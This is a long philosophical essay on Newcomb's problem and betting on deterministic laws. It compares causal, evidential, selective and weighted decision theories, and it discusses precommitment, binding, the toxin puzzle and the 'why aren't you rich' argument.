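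To see where that leads, suppose an agent is 99% confident that a certain set of deterministic laws is true. By raising its hand it bets for them, and by leaving its hand down it bets against them, for the same prize. Let u be its credence that, if these laws are true, the past has determined that it raises its hand. Holding the past fixed gives:

| State | Credence | Would raising the hand win? | Would leaving it down win? |
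|---|---|---|---|
| Laws true, fixed to raise it | 0.99 × u | Yes | Yes, since the laws would then have been false |
| Laws true, fixed to leave it down | 0.99 × (1 − u) | No, since the laws would then have been false | No |
| Laws false | 0.01 | No | Yes |

Betting for the laws wins with probability 0.99u, and betting against them wins with probability 0.99u + 0.01. So the agent should bet *against* a theory it is 99% confident in, whatever it expects itself to do. This result is worse than the one about the past because it doesn't depend on any odd feature of P.

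Holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary would solve this problem. But the past includes whatever the predictor examined, so supposing a different act might mean supposing a different prediction, which favours one-boxing.

### Elga's proof

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga turns this conflict into a proof. People attracted to causal decision theory want to bet on the laws they believe in and to take both boxes when two-boxing causally dominates. Elga argues that no "suppositional" decision theory allows both. Such a theory evaluates an act using the probability of each outcome on the supposition that the agent does it. Causal and evidential decision theory are both suppositional, though they differ in how the act is supposed.

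In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) sets out the two problems side by side. Let D be a set of deterministic laws in which the agent is very confident. Let H be the proposition that the universe began in one of the states that, given D, entail that the agent raises its hand. H is true whichever of these states was the actual one.

| | What raising the hand pays | What leaving it down pays |
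|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | A prize if D is true | The same prize if D is false |
| Problem 2 | $1,000,000 if H is true | $1,000,000 if H is true, plus $1,000 in any case |

The agent should apparently raise its hand in Problem 1, because D is very probably true. In Problem 2 it should leave its hand down, because it can't influence H and doing so gets it an extra $1,000 whether or not H is true.

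The proof assumes that the agent gives no probability to outright contradictions, even when it supposes an act that it won't do. It then runs as follows:

1. To raise its hand in Problem 1, the agent must think D more likely on the supposition that it raises its hand than D's falsehood is on the supposition that it doesn't.
2. If the agent raises its hand and D is true, H must be true as well. So, supposing that it raises its hand, H is at least as likely as D.
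3. If the agent leaves its hand down and H is true, D must be false. So, supposing that it leaves its hand down, H is at most as likely as D's falsehood.
4. H is therefore more likely on the supposition that the agent raises its hand than on the supposition that it doesn't.
5. If the bonus in Problem 2 is small enough compared with the million, the agent should raise its hand there too, which amounts to one-boxing.

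If the agent has a 99% credence in D whichever act it supposes, then H is at least 99% likely if it raises its hand and at most 1% likely if it doesn't. In Problem 2, the expected payoff of raising its hand is therefore higher by at least 0.98 × $1,000,000 − $1,000, or $979,000.

The proof matters for the uncertainty argument because it shows that a causal theorist can't fill the gaps in the table just by finding a cleverer way to suppose that an agent does what the past ruled out. An agent that gives contradictions no weight, and bets on the laws as it should, will treat at least some facts about the past as though they varied with its choice.

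### Fusco's reply

Fusco accepts the algebra but rejects the assumption that the agent uses the same credences in both calculations. Under causal decision theory, the value of an act often depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that it will perform that act. As the agent leans towards an act, the agent's credences about the past change. Different prizes can make the agent lean towards different acts, so an agent that starts with the same credences in both problems may finish with different ones.

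She illustrates this with someone who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken after predicting that the person would stay, or $15 in Secaucus after predicting the trip. If the person starts out 75% confident of staying, and equally confident that the predictor expected it, staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. The person therefore leans towards staying, becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and eventually becomes certain of staying.

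In another problem, a richer predictor has put $20 in the person's bank account if she expected them to stay, and anyone who goes to Secaucus gets $5. This is a small Newcomb's problem. Going is $5 better whatever the predictor expected, so the person goes. Someone can therefore start with the same credences in the two problems and choose differently.

What if the person faces both at once? Fusco adds the payoffs together:

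| | Both expected staying | Both expected going |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Hoboken | $30 | $0 |
| Go to Secaucus | $25 | $20 |

Neither option dominates now. The two are equally good when the person's credence in going is 20%. The person starts at 25%, so going is slightly better. Fusco points out that a causal theorist can accept either answer, because the case is no longer a Newcomb's problem.

This answers the proof if the proof is meant to show an inconsistency, but the New Jersey cases don't settle how to bet on laws of nature. Staying in Hoboken is the right choice in those cases only because the person started out expecting to stay. Someone who started out 75% confident of going would go. But an agent with excellent evidence for a physical theory should bet on that theory, however the agent expects to bet.

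### Is the fault in how agents suppose things?

Gallow defends causal decision theory by arguing that apparent counterexamples to it depend on bad theories of supposition. His cases involve foreknowledge, but they are similar to Ahmed's bets. In one case, a ticket costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. Before the agent decides, a reliable oracle announces that the coin will land tails. If the agent supposes that it buys the ticket and then gives heads its usual 50% chance, buying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, even though the agent knows that the ticket will lose.

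Gallow thinks that causal decision theory gives the right advice if the agent correctly supposes what would happen under each option. Gallow holds that anything causally independent of the choice would have been the same whichever option the agent took. Buying a ticket has no effect on how the coin lands, so if the coin is going to land tails, it would still have landed tails had the agent bought the ticket. Buying the ticket is therefore worth −$50 to an agent that is certain of the oracle's announcement.

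The principle works well for coins. In Betting on the Past, it recommends Bet 1, because P is independent of the choice. But if determinism is true, the principle can't hold without restriction. The past and the laws are both independent of the agent's choice, and together they entail what the agent does. If both would have been the same whatever the agent did, the agent would have done the same thing too, so there is no different act to suppose. Gallow is probably right that theories of supposition are partly responsible, but Elga's proof suggests that no improvement to them will give causal theorists everything they want.

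Gallow also describes a case in which an agent is right to ignore news about its own act. The agent can take $1 or $100, and the oracle says that it will take $1. The agent should obviously try for the $100. As it leans that way, it gets evidence that the oracle was wrong or that its own memory of the announcement is mistaken. An agent that treated the announcement as settled would have no reason to take the larger sum. This case supports setting aside evidence about which act is coming when the payoffs don't depend on that evidence, but in Ahmed's bet they depend only on that evidence.

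### Selective Causal Decision Theory

Sandgren and Williamson would leave out only impossible outcomes. They imagine Simone, who is certain that determinism is true and can bet on a proposition about the past to which she gives a credence of 0.99. If she accepts the bet, she wins a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that if the proposition is true, she is bound to refuse the bet. In ordinary causal decision theory, the expected value of accepting is 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, although the only possible result of accepting is that she loses $10.

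They agree that she would win the car if she accepted and the proposition were true. But she could win it only if the laws were different, so they think it would be wishful to accept the bet for that reason. Their Selective Causal Decision Theory has three steps:

1. Identify the outcomes that it would be futile to aim for, because they would certainly violate the laws.
2. For each act A, set aside the dependency hypotheses that make A futile, and scale up the agent's credences in the others.
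3. Calculate A's causal expected utility with the adjusted credences.

If F stands for the hypotheses set aside for act A, the formula is:

Value(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ | not F) × u(A & Kᵢ)

Accepting the bet is now worth −$10 to Simone and refusing is worth nothing, so she refuses. In Betting on the Past, with determinism certain, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1. Ordinary causal decision theory can disregard a whole column of a table only by giving it zero credence, whereas the selective version can disregard a single cell.

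Sandgren and Williamson deny that this is evidential decision theory under another name. They exclude an outcome because it would be futile to aim for it, not because the act is evidence against it. An agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether the past rules out either act, even if the agent believes in determinism, so no outcome is excluded and two-boxing is better by the usual $1,000.

Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, agrees that their theory deals with Ahmed's counterexamples but doubts that it always recommends two-boxing. It might not do so when the predictor is known to work out the agent's choice from the past and deterministic laws, and never to make a mistake. A full box then guarantees one-boxing, and an empty box guarantees two-boxing. The agent should therefore exclude both outcomes in which the predictor is wrong,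 which leaves $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

If the agent is only 99.99% sure that the predictor works this way, the advice may switch back to two-boxing. Sandgren and Williamson leave open how certain an agent must be before it excludes an outcome. On a strict reading it must be completely certain, so even this slight doubt brings the excluded outcomes back and the advice switches. They think such a jump can be reasonable, because the outcomes have gone from impossible to unlikely. On a more lenient reading, high confidence is enough, but then the agent must choose a threshold, and a tiny change in confidence can still reverse the advice.

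An agent that doubts whether its choice is open also has a problem with how it divides up the states. Suppose Suzie is 1% confident that her choice is open, and thinks it equally likely to be fixed to either bet. If she uses the three-column table, she leaves out the possibility that she is fixed to Bet 1 when she evaluates Bet 2. Bet 2 is then worth (0.495 × $1 − 0.01 × $10) / 0.505, or about $0.78, and Bet 1 is worth −$1, so she should take Bet 2.

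But dependency hypotheses only need to specify how the outcomes depend on the acts. "Fixed to Bet 1" and "open" lead to the same losses, so she could reasonably merge them into one column in which P is false. Taking Bet 2 is possible in some of these cases, so on the strict reading she can't exclude the column. Bet 2 is then worth 0.495 × $1 − 0.505 × $10, or about −$4.56, and she should take Bet 1.

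Sandgren and Williamson say that the way a decision is framed matters, and in Newcomb's problem, too, it determines the advice. With one column for a full box and another for an empty one, the agent two-boxes. With separate columns for fixed and open choices, it drops the impossible pairs and one-boxes, as in the earlier calculation. So an agent with Suzie's doubts can't use the merged columns to justify two-boxing and the separate ones to justify Bet 2 unless it can explain why the two problems need different treatment.

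### Weighting by doubt about determinism

Boris Kment makes the agent's doubt part of the theory. According to *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023), an agent should ask, for each option, how likely a good outcome is in the possible worlds where it takes that option and everything its decision doesn't affect is as it actually is. In evaluating each option, it should assume that the option is compatible with those facts.

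This produces a mixture of the two familiar theories. If the unaffected facts determine the act, assuming that one-boxing is compatible with them means assuming that they determine one-boxing. The agent then learns something about the past from the option it is considering, as in evidential decision theory. If the facts leave the act open, the assumption adds nothing, and the agent uses causal decision theory. An agent that doesn't know which is true takes a weighted average:

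Value(A) = (1 − q) × (evidential value of A if the choice is fixed) + q × (causal value of A if the choice is open)

In Betting on the Past, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth (1 − q) × $1 − q × $10. These match the earlier evidential figures, so Suzie should take Bet 2 if q is below 2/11. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is always right about fixed choices, one-boxing is worth $999,000 more than two-boxing if the choice is fixed and $1,000 less if it is open. The agent should therefore two-box only if it is more than 99.9% confident that its choice is open.

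Kment presents the theory as giving the right answers in both Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's cases, where the right answer in Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes. The theory favours that answer if the agent has no doubt that its choice is open, but even slight doubts make it favour one-boxing. It gives a clear reason to treat fixed and open cases differently, but it gives the fixed cases far more influence than they would have if the options were tied in them.

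### Reasons to assume that the choice is open

Dropping impossible pairs and weighting by doubt both keep the fixed cases in the calculation. Only an agent that assumes openness decides on the open cases alone. Solomon favoured this solution in his 2018 talk, and his argument for it closely resembles the uncertainty argument, though it concerns how an agent should *represent* its decision:

1. If the choice is open, leaving out the fixed possibilities makes the agent's credences more accurate.
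2. If the choice is fixed in a "fatalist" way, it doesn't matter whether the agent leaves them out.
3. If the choice is fixed in a way that depends on deliberation, the agent's decision about how to represent it must be fixed as well.

Leaving out the fixed possibilities would dominate if there were only the first two cases. The third case starts a regress, because the agent must then decide how to represent its decision about representation, and this further decision may be fixed too. Solomon says the agent can stop the regress only by assuming that none of these decisions is fixed in the deliberation-dependent way.

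Solomon thus distinguishes choices fixed regardless of deliberation from choices fixed through it, a distinction missing from the uncertainty argument. But the assumption that stops the regress also rules out the cases that cause the problem. An agent might need to make this assumption to use causal decision theory at all, which would give the agent a practical reason to make it but no evidence that it is true.

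Statisticians have a method that does something similar without any claim about freedom. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, represents a situation as a set of equations, each giving one variable in terms of its causes. The equation for smoking might include a person's genes and everything else that leads people to smoke. To work out what would happen if the person didn't smoke, one deletes that equation and sets smoking to "no" in the other equations. The person's genes stay as they were, because smoking doesn't cause them.

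In Newcomb's problem, this method removes whatever fixed the agent's act but leaves the prediction unchanged, so two-boxing gains $1,000. The method is a clear way to calculate the effect of an act imposed from outside, but Ahmed's bet shows its limits as advice. The bet concerns P, the proposition that the past determined the act, and deleting the equation for the act removes that dependence on the past.

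Another way to leave out the fixed cases is to deny that they involve decisions. Sobel argued that an agent can't consistently think both acts are open if only one of them is possible. Sandgren and Williamson reply that compatibilists deny this, and that if Sobel were right, a determinist would never face a decision. Joyce's more careful version is that an agent faces no real decision when it describes the possible states in so much detail that each one entails an act, because it is then only finding out what it will do. Someone choosing whether to carry an umbrella can avoid that much detail by considering only whether it will rain, but the agent in Ahmed's bet can't, because the payoffs depend on what the past determined.

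Sandgren and Williamson have a case in which neither this reply nor leaving out whole columns gives sensible advice. An agent has three options, and each possible state of the past rules out one of them:

| | Past rules out A | Past rules out B | Past rules out C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $100 (impossible) | $0 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $0 (impossible) | $10 |
| Option C | $10 | $10 | $0 (impossible) |

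Ordinary causal decision theory counts the $100 that option A would pay in the one state where A is impossible. If the three states are equally likely, A is therefore worth about $33, and B and C about $7 each. But the agent should plainly take B or C, because each pays $10 whenever it is possible, while A pays nothing whenever it is possible. The theory can't reach this answer by ignoring every state that restricts the agent's choice, because that would leave no states. It would also be wrong to say that the agent has no decision to make, since each state leaves two options open. Selective Causal Decision Theory gives the right answer by removing the three impossible combinations of option and state.

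### What each approach recommends

These approaches give very different advice to an agent that is 1% confident its choice is open. The figures below assume that the choice is equally likely to be fixed to either act, that the predictor is always right about fixed choices, and that the opaque box is 50% likely to be full if the choice is open. The last column gives the expected advantage of the recommended act.

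| Approach | Betting on the Past | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty argument | Bet 1, by $0.09 | Two-box, by $10 |
| Assume openness | Bet 1, by $9 | Two-box, by $1,000 |
| Count impossible outcomes | Bet 1, by $9 | Two-box, by $1,000 |
| Selective theory, merged columns | Bet 1, by $3.56 | Two-box, by $1,000 |
| Selective theory, separate columns | Bet 2, by $1.78 | One-box, by about $979,200 |
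| Kment's weighted average | Bet 2, by $1.89 | One-box, by $989,000 |

No approach recommends both Bet 2 and two boxes to this agent. Some approaches avoid Bet 1, which the agent expects to lose, by counting the cases in which the choice is already fixed. But once those cases count, the million dollars in Newcomb's problem outweighs the $1,000, so these approaches recommend taking one box. The approaches that recommend two boxes also lead the agent to take Bet 1.

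The only repair that supports deciding on the open cases alone is to assume that the choice is open. A causal theorist who, like Schwarz, finds Ahmed's bet unconvincing may accept the drawbacks of this assumption. But an agent that makes it gives no weight to its doubt about whether the choice is open and takes both boxes for the full $1,000, just as it would if it had never wondered whether its choice was fixed.

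## What if an earlier commitment, or the agent's design, has fixed the choice?

An agent's own history may also make it doubt that its choice is open. It may have committed to one-boxing years ago, or someone may have built it to one-box, and it may not be sure that the commitment or the design still holds. The claim that trying makes no difference when the choice is fixed is most plausible here, since people make commitments so that their second thoughts will have no effect. But an agent that accepts the uncertainty argument may find it hard to make such a commitment.

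### Committing before the predictor looks

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the story into two stages, before and after the predictor has gathered the information it will use. In the first stage, the agent can still influence whether the million goes into the box, so Burgess advises it to commit to one-boxing. He accepts that an agent in the second stage should take both boxes, but by then it can affect only $1,000.

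A commitment can affect the prediction only if the agent makes it before the predictor gathers its information, even if the predictor fills the boxes later. If the predictor scans the agent's brain on Monday, fills the boxes on Wednesday and lets the agent choose on Friday, a commitment made on Tuesday is too late to affect the prediction.

Most two-boxers agree that an agent should commit to one box before the prediction if it can, and Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls this uncontroversial. Causal decision theory supports committing because the commitment helps cause the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, a committed agent can expect $990,000 and an uncommitted two-boxer $11,000. After the scan, leaving the $1,000 has no good effect, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. The agent applies the same rule both times but can influence less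 after the scan.

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the predictor has looked yet, and let w be its credence that it hasn't. (This calculation is not Burgess's.) Committing costs the $1,000 the agent would otherwise take, and if the predictor hasn't looked, it raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%. The expected gain is therefore w × $980,000 − $1,000, which is positive if w is above about 0.1%, so a causal decision theorist should commit even when it is probably too late.

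But a causal decision theorist has no reason to adopt one-boxing for every possible prediction. In a comment under Carlsmith's post *Can you control the past*, two imaginary causal decision theorists agree to one-box only when the prediction comes after their agreement. If they face the problem unexpectedly, they still take both boxes.

### Newcomb's problem as time inconsistency

Economists call a person's preferences time-inconsistent when what they want to do at the moment of choice differs from what they earlier wanted their future self to do. In *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, Halperin gives the example of someone who wants their future self to eat half a cookie but eats all of it once it is in front of them. He thinks Newcomb's problem is another example. In his view, an agent deciding beforehand should commit to taking one box if it can, and an agent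 deciding at the boxes should take both, so the question has no answer until someone specifies when the agent is deciding.

Halperin's main parallel is with central banks, which Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter compared with Newcomb's problem in 1982. A bank can raise employment for a while by creating more inflation than the public expected. It would therefore like to promise low inflation and then break the promise. The public foresees this, so the bank ends up with high inflation and no extra employment. The four possible results have the same ranking in both problems:

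| Ranking | Newcomb's problem | Central bank |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Two-box after the predictor expected one-boxing | Raise inflation after the public expected it to stay low |
| Second | One-box, as the predictor expected | Keep inflation low, as the public expected |
| Third | Two-box, as the predictor expected | Raise inflation, as the public expected |
| Worst | One-box after the predictor expected two-boxing | Keep inflation low after the public expected it to rise |

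Halperin also suggests treating the predictor as a player in a game instead of as part of the agent's surroundings. Weber (2016) does this in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, with only minimal assumptions about what the predictor wants, and likewise connects the problem with commitment.

The parallel makes it easier to see how someone can consistently favour committing to one box and later favour taking both. It doesn't refute one-boxers, because in the usual story the agent is explicitly deciding after the predictor has filled the boxes, and an evidential decision theorist thinks the agent should take one box at that point. Halperin says he can't work out what the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory means in the contexts he cares about, so he doesn't try to settle it.

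### Intending is not enough

A commitment has to be more than a good intention. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you $1 million if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. If you had the intention, you get the money in the morning, whether or not you later drink the toxin. So you have a reason to intend to drink it, but you will have no reason to drink it once you have the money. If you can foresee this, it is hard to see how you could form the intention.

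The same thing can happen to an agent that resolves to take one box while expecting to accept an argument for taking both. Panickssery similarly objects to advice to commit, arguing that saying "I pre-commit" doesn't commit the speaker, and that someone who really has committed has no choice left to make.

Schwarz calls a successful commitment "binding", a term from a 2004 paper by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. An agent that binds itself turns its future self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without considering what it knows or wants by then. Schwarz thinks no agent facing the boxes can rationally *decide* to take only one. A rational agent might still take only one if it bound itself earlier, because it would no longer be making a decision.

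Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves, and Schwarz has some sympathy with this. That ability would help in other situations too. In game theory, for instance, rational players often do badly because they can't make a threat or promise that others will believe.

### Trying to break the commitment

Suppose an agent tried to bind itself to one-boxing before the scan. It is now at the boxes and 99% sure that the binding holds. If the binding holds, the agent will take one box whatever it tries, but if the binding has failed, the agent can gain $1,000 by taking both. According to the uncertainty argument, trying to two-box therefore has an expected gain of $10, so the agent should try to break its own commitment.

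The dominance argument's usual weakness is that determinism usually fixes a choice through the agent's reasoning. That weakness is absent here, because an earlier commitment or design that binds the agent fixes the choice regardless of deliberation, so trying to take both boxes and trying to take one lead to the same result.

Some commitments would hold even if the agent followed this advice. Panickssery mentions someone who can't reach the second box because of an injury. That person can accept the argument, try to take both boxes and fail, and the million will still be in the opaque box. But most commitments are promises, habits or resolutions, which last only as long as the agent refuses to act on reasons for dropping them, including the uncertainty argument. If an agent resolves to take one box and then tries to take both in case the resolution has failed, the attempt itself breaks the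 resolution.

A predictor that knows this will treat the two sorts of agent differently. Let q again be the credence that the choice is open, which here means the credence that the binding has failed. Suppose the predictor always foresees whether the binding will hold and what the agent will do if it doesn't. If the agent accepts the argument, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty whenever the binding is going to fail, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that would take one box anyway gets $1,000,000 in the same situation. Being open to the argument therefore costs q × $999,000 on average:

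| Credence that the binding has failed (q) | Expected gain at the boxes from trying to two-box | Average cost of being an agent that accepts the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500 | $499,500 |
| 0.1 | $100 | $99,900 |
| 0.01 | $10 | $9,990 |
| 0 | $0 | $0 |

A causal decision theorist can accept both columns of figures. The gain is what the agent can still bring about at the boxes, and the cost is what it could have avoided by becoming a different sort of agent before the scan. With q at 0.01, causal decision theory implies that the agent should have been willing to pay almost $9,990 before the scan to make itself unresponsive to the argument, but that at the boxes it should follow the argument for the $10 gain.

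### Submitting a program

These two pieces of advice are easiest to tell apart when they go to different parties. In a version that circulates on LessWrong, a person writes a program to choose between one box and two. A programmer who never makes mistakes reads the code and puts the million in the opaque box only if the code takes one box. The program then runs, and its author collects the money.

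Everybody would submit a program that takes one box. The author's choice of code causes the programmer to fill the box, so causal and evidential decision theory agree. Writing a program that outputs a promise to one-box when asked but takes both boxes when it runs wouldn't help, because the programmer reads both instructions. The author should also leave out the uncertainty argument, because if the code includes a line for taking both boxes whenever the program detects that it still can, the programmer will see it and leave the box empty.

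Once the program is running, it has no decision to make. Only its author had one, so Panickssery's comparison with a wired circuit fits this case well.

Halperin points out that this version takes for granted a power to commit. Game theorists have studied games in which each player submits a program that the others can read, and rational players often do better in them than in ordinary games. He thinks these games tacitly assume the same power, since nobody can change their program after submitting it. If the code's author could rewrite it after the programmer had filled the boxes, they would want it to take both boxes, and a programmer who expected this would leave the opaque box empty.

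The December 2025 reply to Panickssery's post also separates the choice in the moment from the choice of what kind of agent to be. Even a perfect predictor doesn't interfere with the latter, because the agent makes that choice before the predictor arrives. The reply proposes that decision theorists study this earlier choice and look for one theory that handles both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. According to the reply, causal decision theory fails in Newcomb's problem and evidential decision theory fails in the smoking lesion.

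In the comments, Panickssery rejected the search for a single theory because she saw no reason to expect one theory to do best at two different goals. The other author agreed that using one theory for both would be unwise, but still preferred the question about procedures. They therefore have little to disagree about. The program's author should choose a one-boxing procedure, and the uncertainty argument doesn't help with that choice because it applies only to someone already facing the boxes.

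Some people hope to apply the author's answer to the boxes. A commenter on Panickssery's original post suggested acting as though you had made every commitment you should have made, even if you never had the chance. Panickssery asked how anyone becomes an agent that does this. They must either commit in time or have been like that from the start, and she thinks most people can rule out the latter. This is a good objection to the idea that a two-boxer can choose at the boxes to have been a one-boxer all along. It is weaker against someone who simply follows the commenter's rule, because if that person takes one box, the predictor may well have foreseen it even though they never made a commitment.

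### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers often put their case as a taunt, asking why two-boxers leave with $1,000 while one-boxers leave with $1 million if two-boxing is so rational.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, quote two well-known answers. Allan Gibbard and William Harper wrote in 1978 that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. David Lewis added in 1981 that two-boxers "were never given any choice about whether to have a million". Causal theorists compare the predictor to a powerful being that rewards people for believing that the sky is green, which would make the believers rich but their belief no more reasonable.

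The comparison with belief isn't quite fair, because anyone can pick up one box, whereas few people can make themselves believe that the sky is green. A stronger reply uses a version in which both boxes are transparent. An agent that sees the million can take it with or without the extra $1,000. Causal decision theory still recommends taking both boxes, and evidential decision theory now does too, because the choice can't provide any further evidence about what is inside. Yet as Schwarz notes in his discussion of functional decision theory, those who leave the $1,000 still do better as a group. If wealth shows who is rational, an agent that can see both the $1 million and the $1,000 should leave the $1,000.

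When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also applied to transparent boxes. They liked the idea that committing to one-boxing would make the million likely to be there, and were not evidential decision theorists. The taunt supports their idea better than it supports evidential decision theory.

It might also seem to support binding oneself now, in case a predictor ever turns up. Wolfgang Spohn recommends this. Schwarz replies with a case that he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but a demon has tried to work out what the agent would do in the *original* problem. It puts the million in the opaque box only if it thinks the agent would two-box there. Everyone should take both boxes in the new game, and everyone would. If the predictor and the demon never make mistakes, the results are:

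| | Original problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that one-boxes in the original | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent that two-boxes in the original | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent equally likely to face either game gets $500 more on average if it is a two-boxer. A one-boxer does better only if more than about 50.03% of the games are of the original kind. Schwarz sees no way to tell which game is more likely without knowing more about the world, and he thinks the two are equally fair.

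A commenter on Schwarz's post objects that people face games like the original all the time. They judge one another's character to decide whom to trust, and trustworthy people benefit, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This seems right, and is a good reason to become reliable. But most of the benefit has an ordinary causal explanation. Panickssery thinks keeping to cooperative behaviour makes sense when it leads observers to trust you, or when deceiving them would be too difficult or would ruin your reputation. None of this gives an agent a reason to leave the $1,000 in a game it will play once and nobody else will hear about.

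Arif Ahmed uses the two-boxer's own reasoning to argue against this defence. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz states the principle behind two-boxing roughly as a rule against choosing an act when you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports one for *sequences* of choices, and he describes a case in which causal decision theory violates the second principle. He concludes that the first principle is unsupported. A causal theorist could answer that nobody makes a whole sequence of choices at once, unless they can bind themselves. An agent that can bind itself to the better sequence has a causal reason to do so.

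### Does coherence require one-boxing?

Viger and colleagues deny that the choice at the boxes is a separate decision. In their version, a game show's oracle, Cassandra, interviews contestants before the show and predicts their choices correctly 99% of the time. They argue that a rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions must fit together over time. On their view, the psychological make-up that Cassandra detects in the interview causes both the final choice and the contents of the box. A contestant who won the million by taking one box would have won only $1,000 if she had taken both, because to take both she would have had to be a different sort of person, and Cassandra would have noticed.

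They compare the decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, yet golfers can't hit a good shot without it. A golfer with an injured shoulder might reason that once the ball is on its way, she has already hit it well or badly, so she may as well stop swinging. This looks like a dominance argument, but if she plans her swings this way, she will keep hitting bad shots.

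A two-boxer can explain what goes wrong without giving up dominance. The golfer's plan to stop early causes the bad shot because it spoils the part of the swing before the ball leaves. This is like a plan that an agent makes before the interview in Newcomb's problem, when two-boxers agree that the agent should plan to take one box. But a golfer who has already hit a good shot and then feels a sharp pain should stop her swing if she can.

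Coherence is also a doubtful reason for everyone to take one box. Viger and colleagues say that a committed one-boxer who switched at the last moment would be acting against her own psychological history, and therefore irrationally. By that standard, a philosophy student who has defended two-boxing for years should take both boxes, since taking one would go against *her* history. Viger and colleagues think she should have been a different kind of person from the outset. That advice applies before the interview and doesn't settle what she should do now. They also accept that the final choice only reveals the chooser's nature and doesn't cause the million to be in the box, as causal decision theorists have always said.

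They make one exception. If a contestant falls ill just before the show and a friend whom Cassandra never interviewed takes her place, they agree that the friend should take both boxes, because her choice has no connection with the prediction. Their view also applies to a player who doesn't know whether she is the contestant or the substitute. Taking both boxes gains her $1,000 if she is the substitute and, at 99% accuracy, costs her about $979,000 on average if she is the contestant. On their view, she should take both only if she is about 99.9% sure that she is the substitute, whereas a causal decision theorist would tell her to take both in either case.
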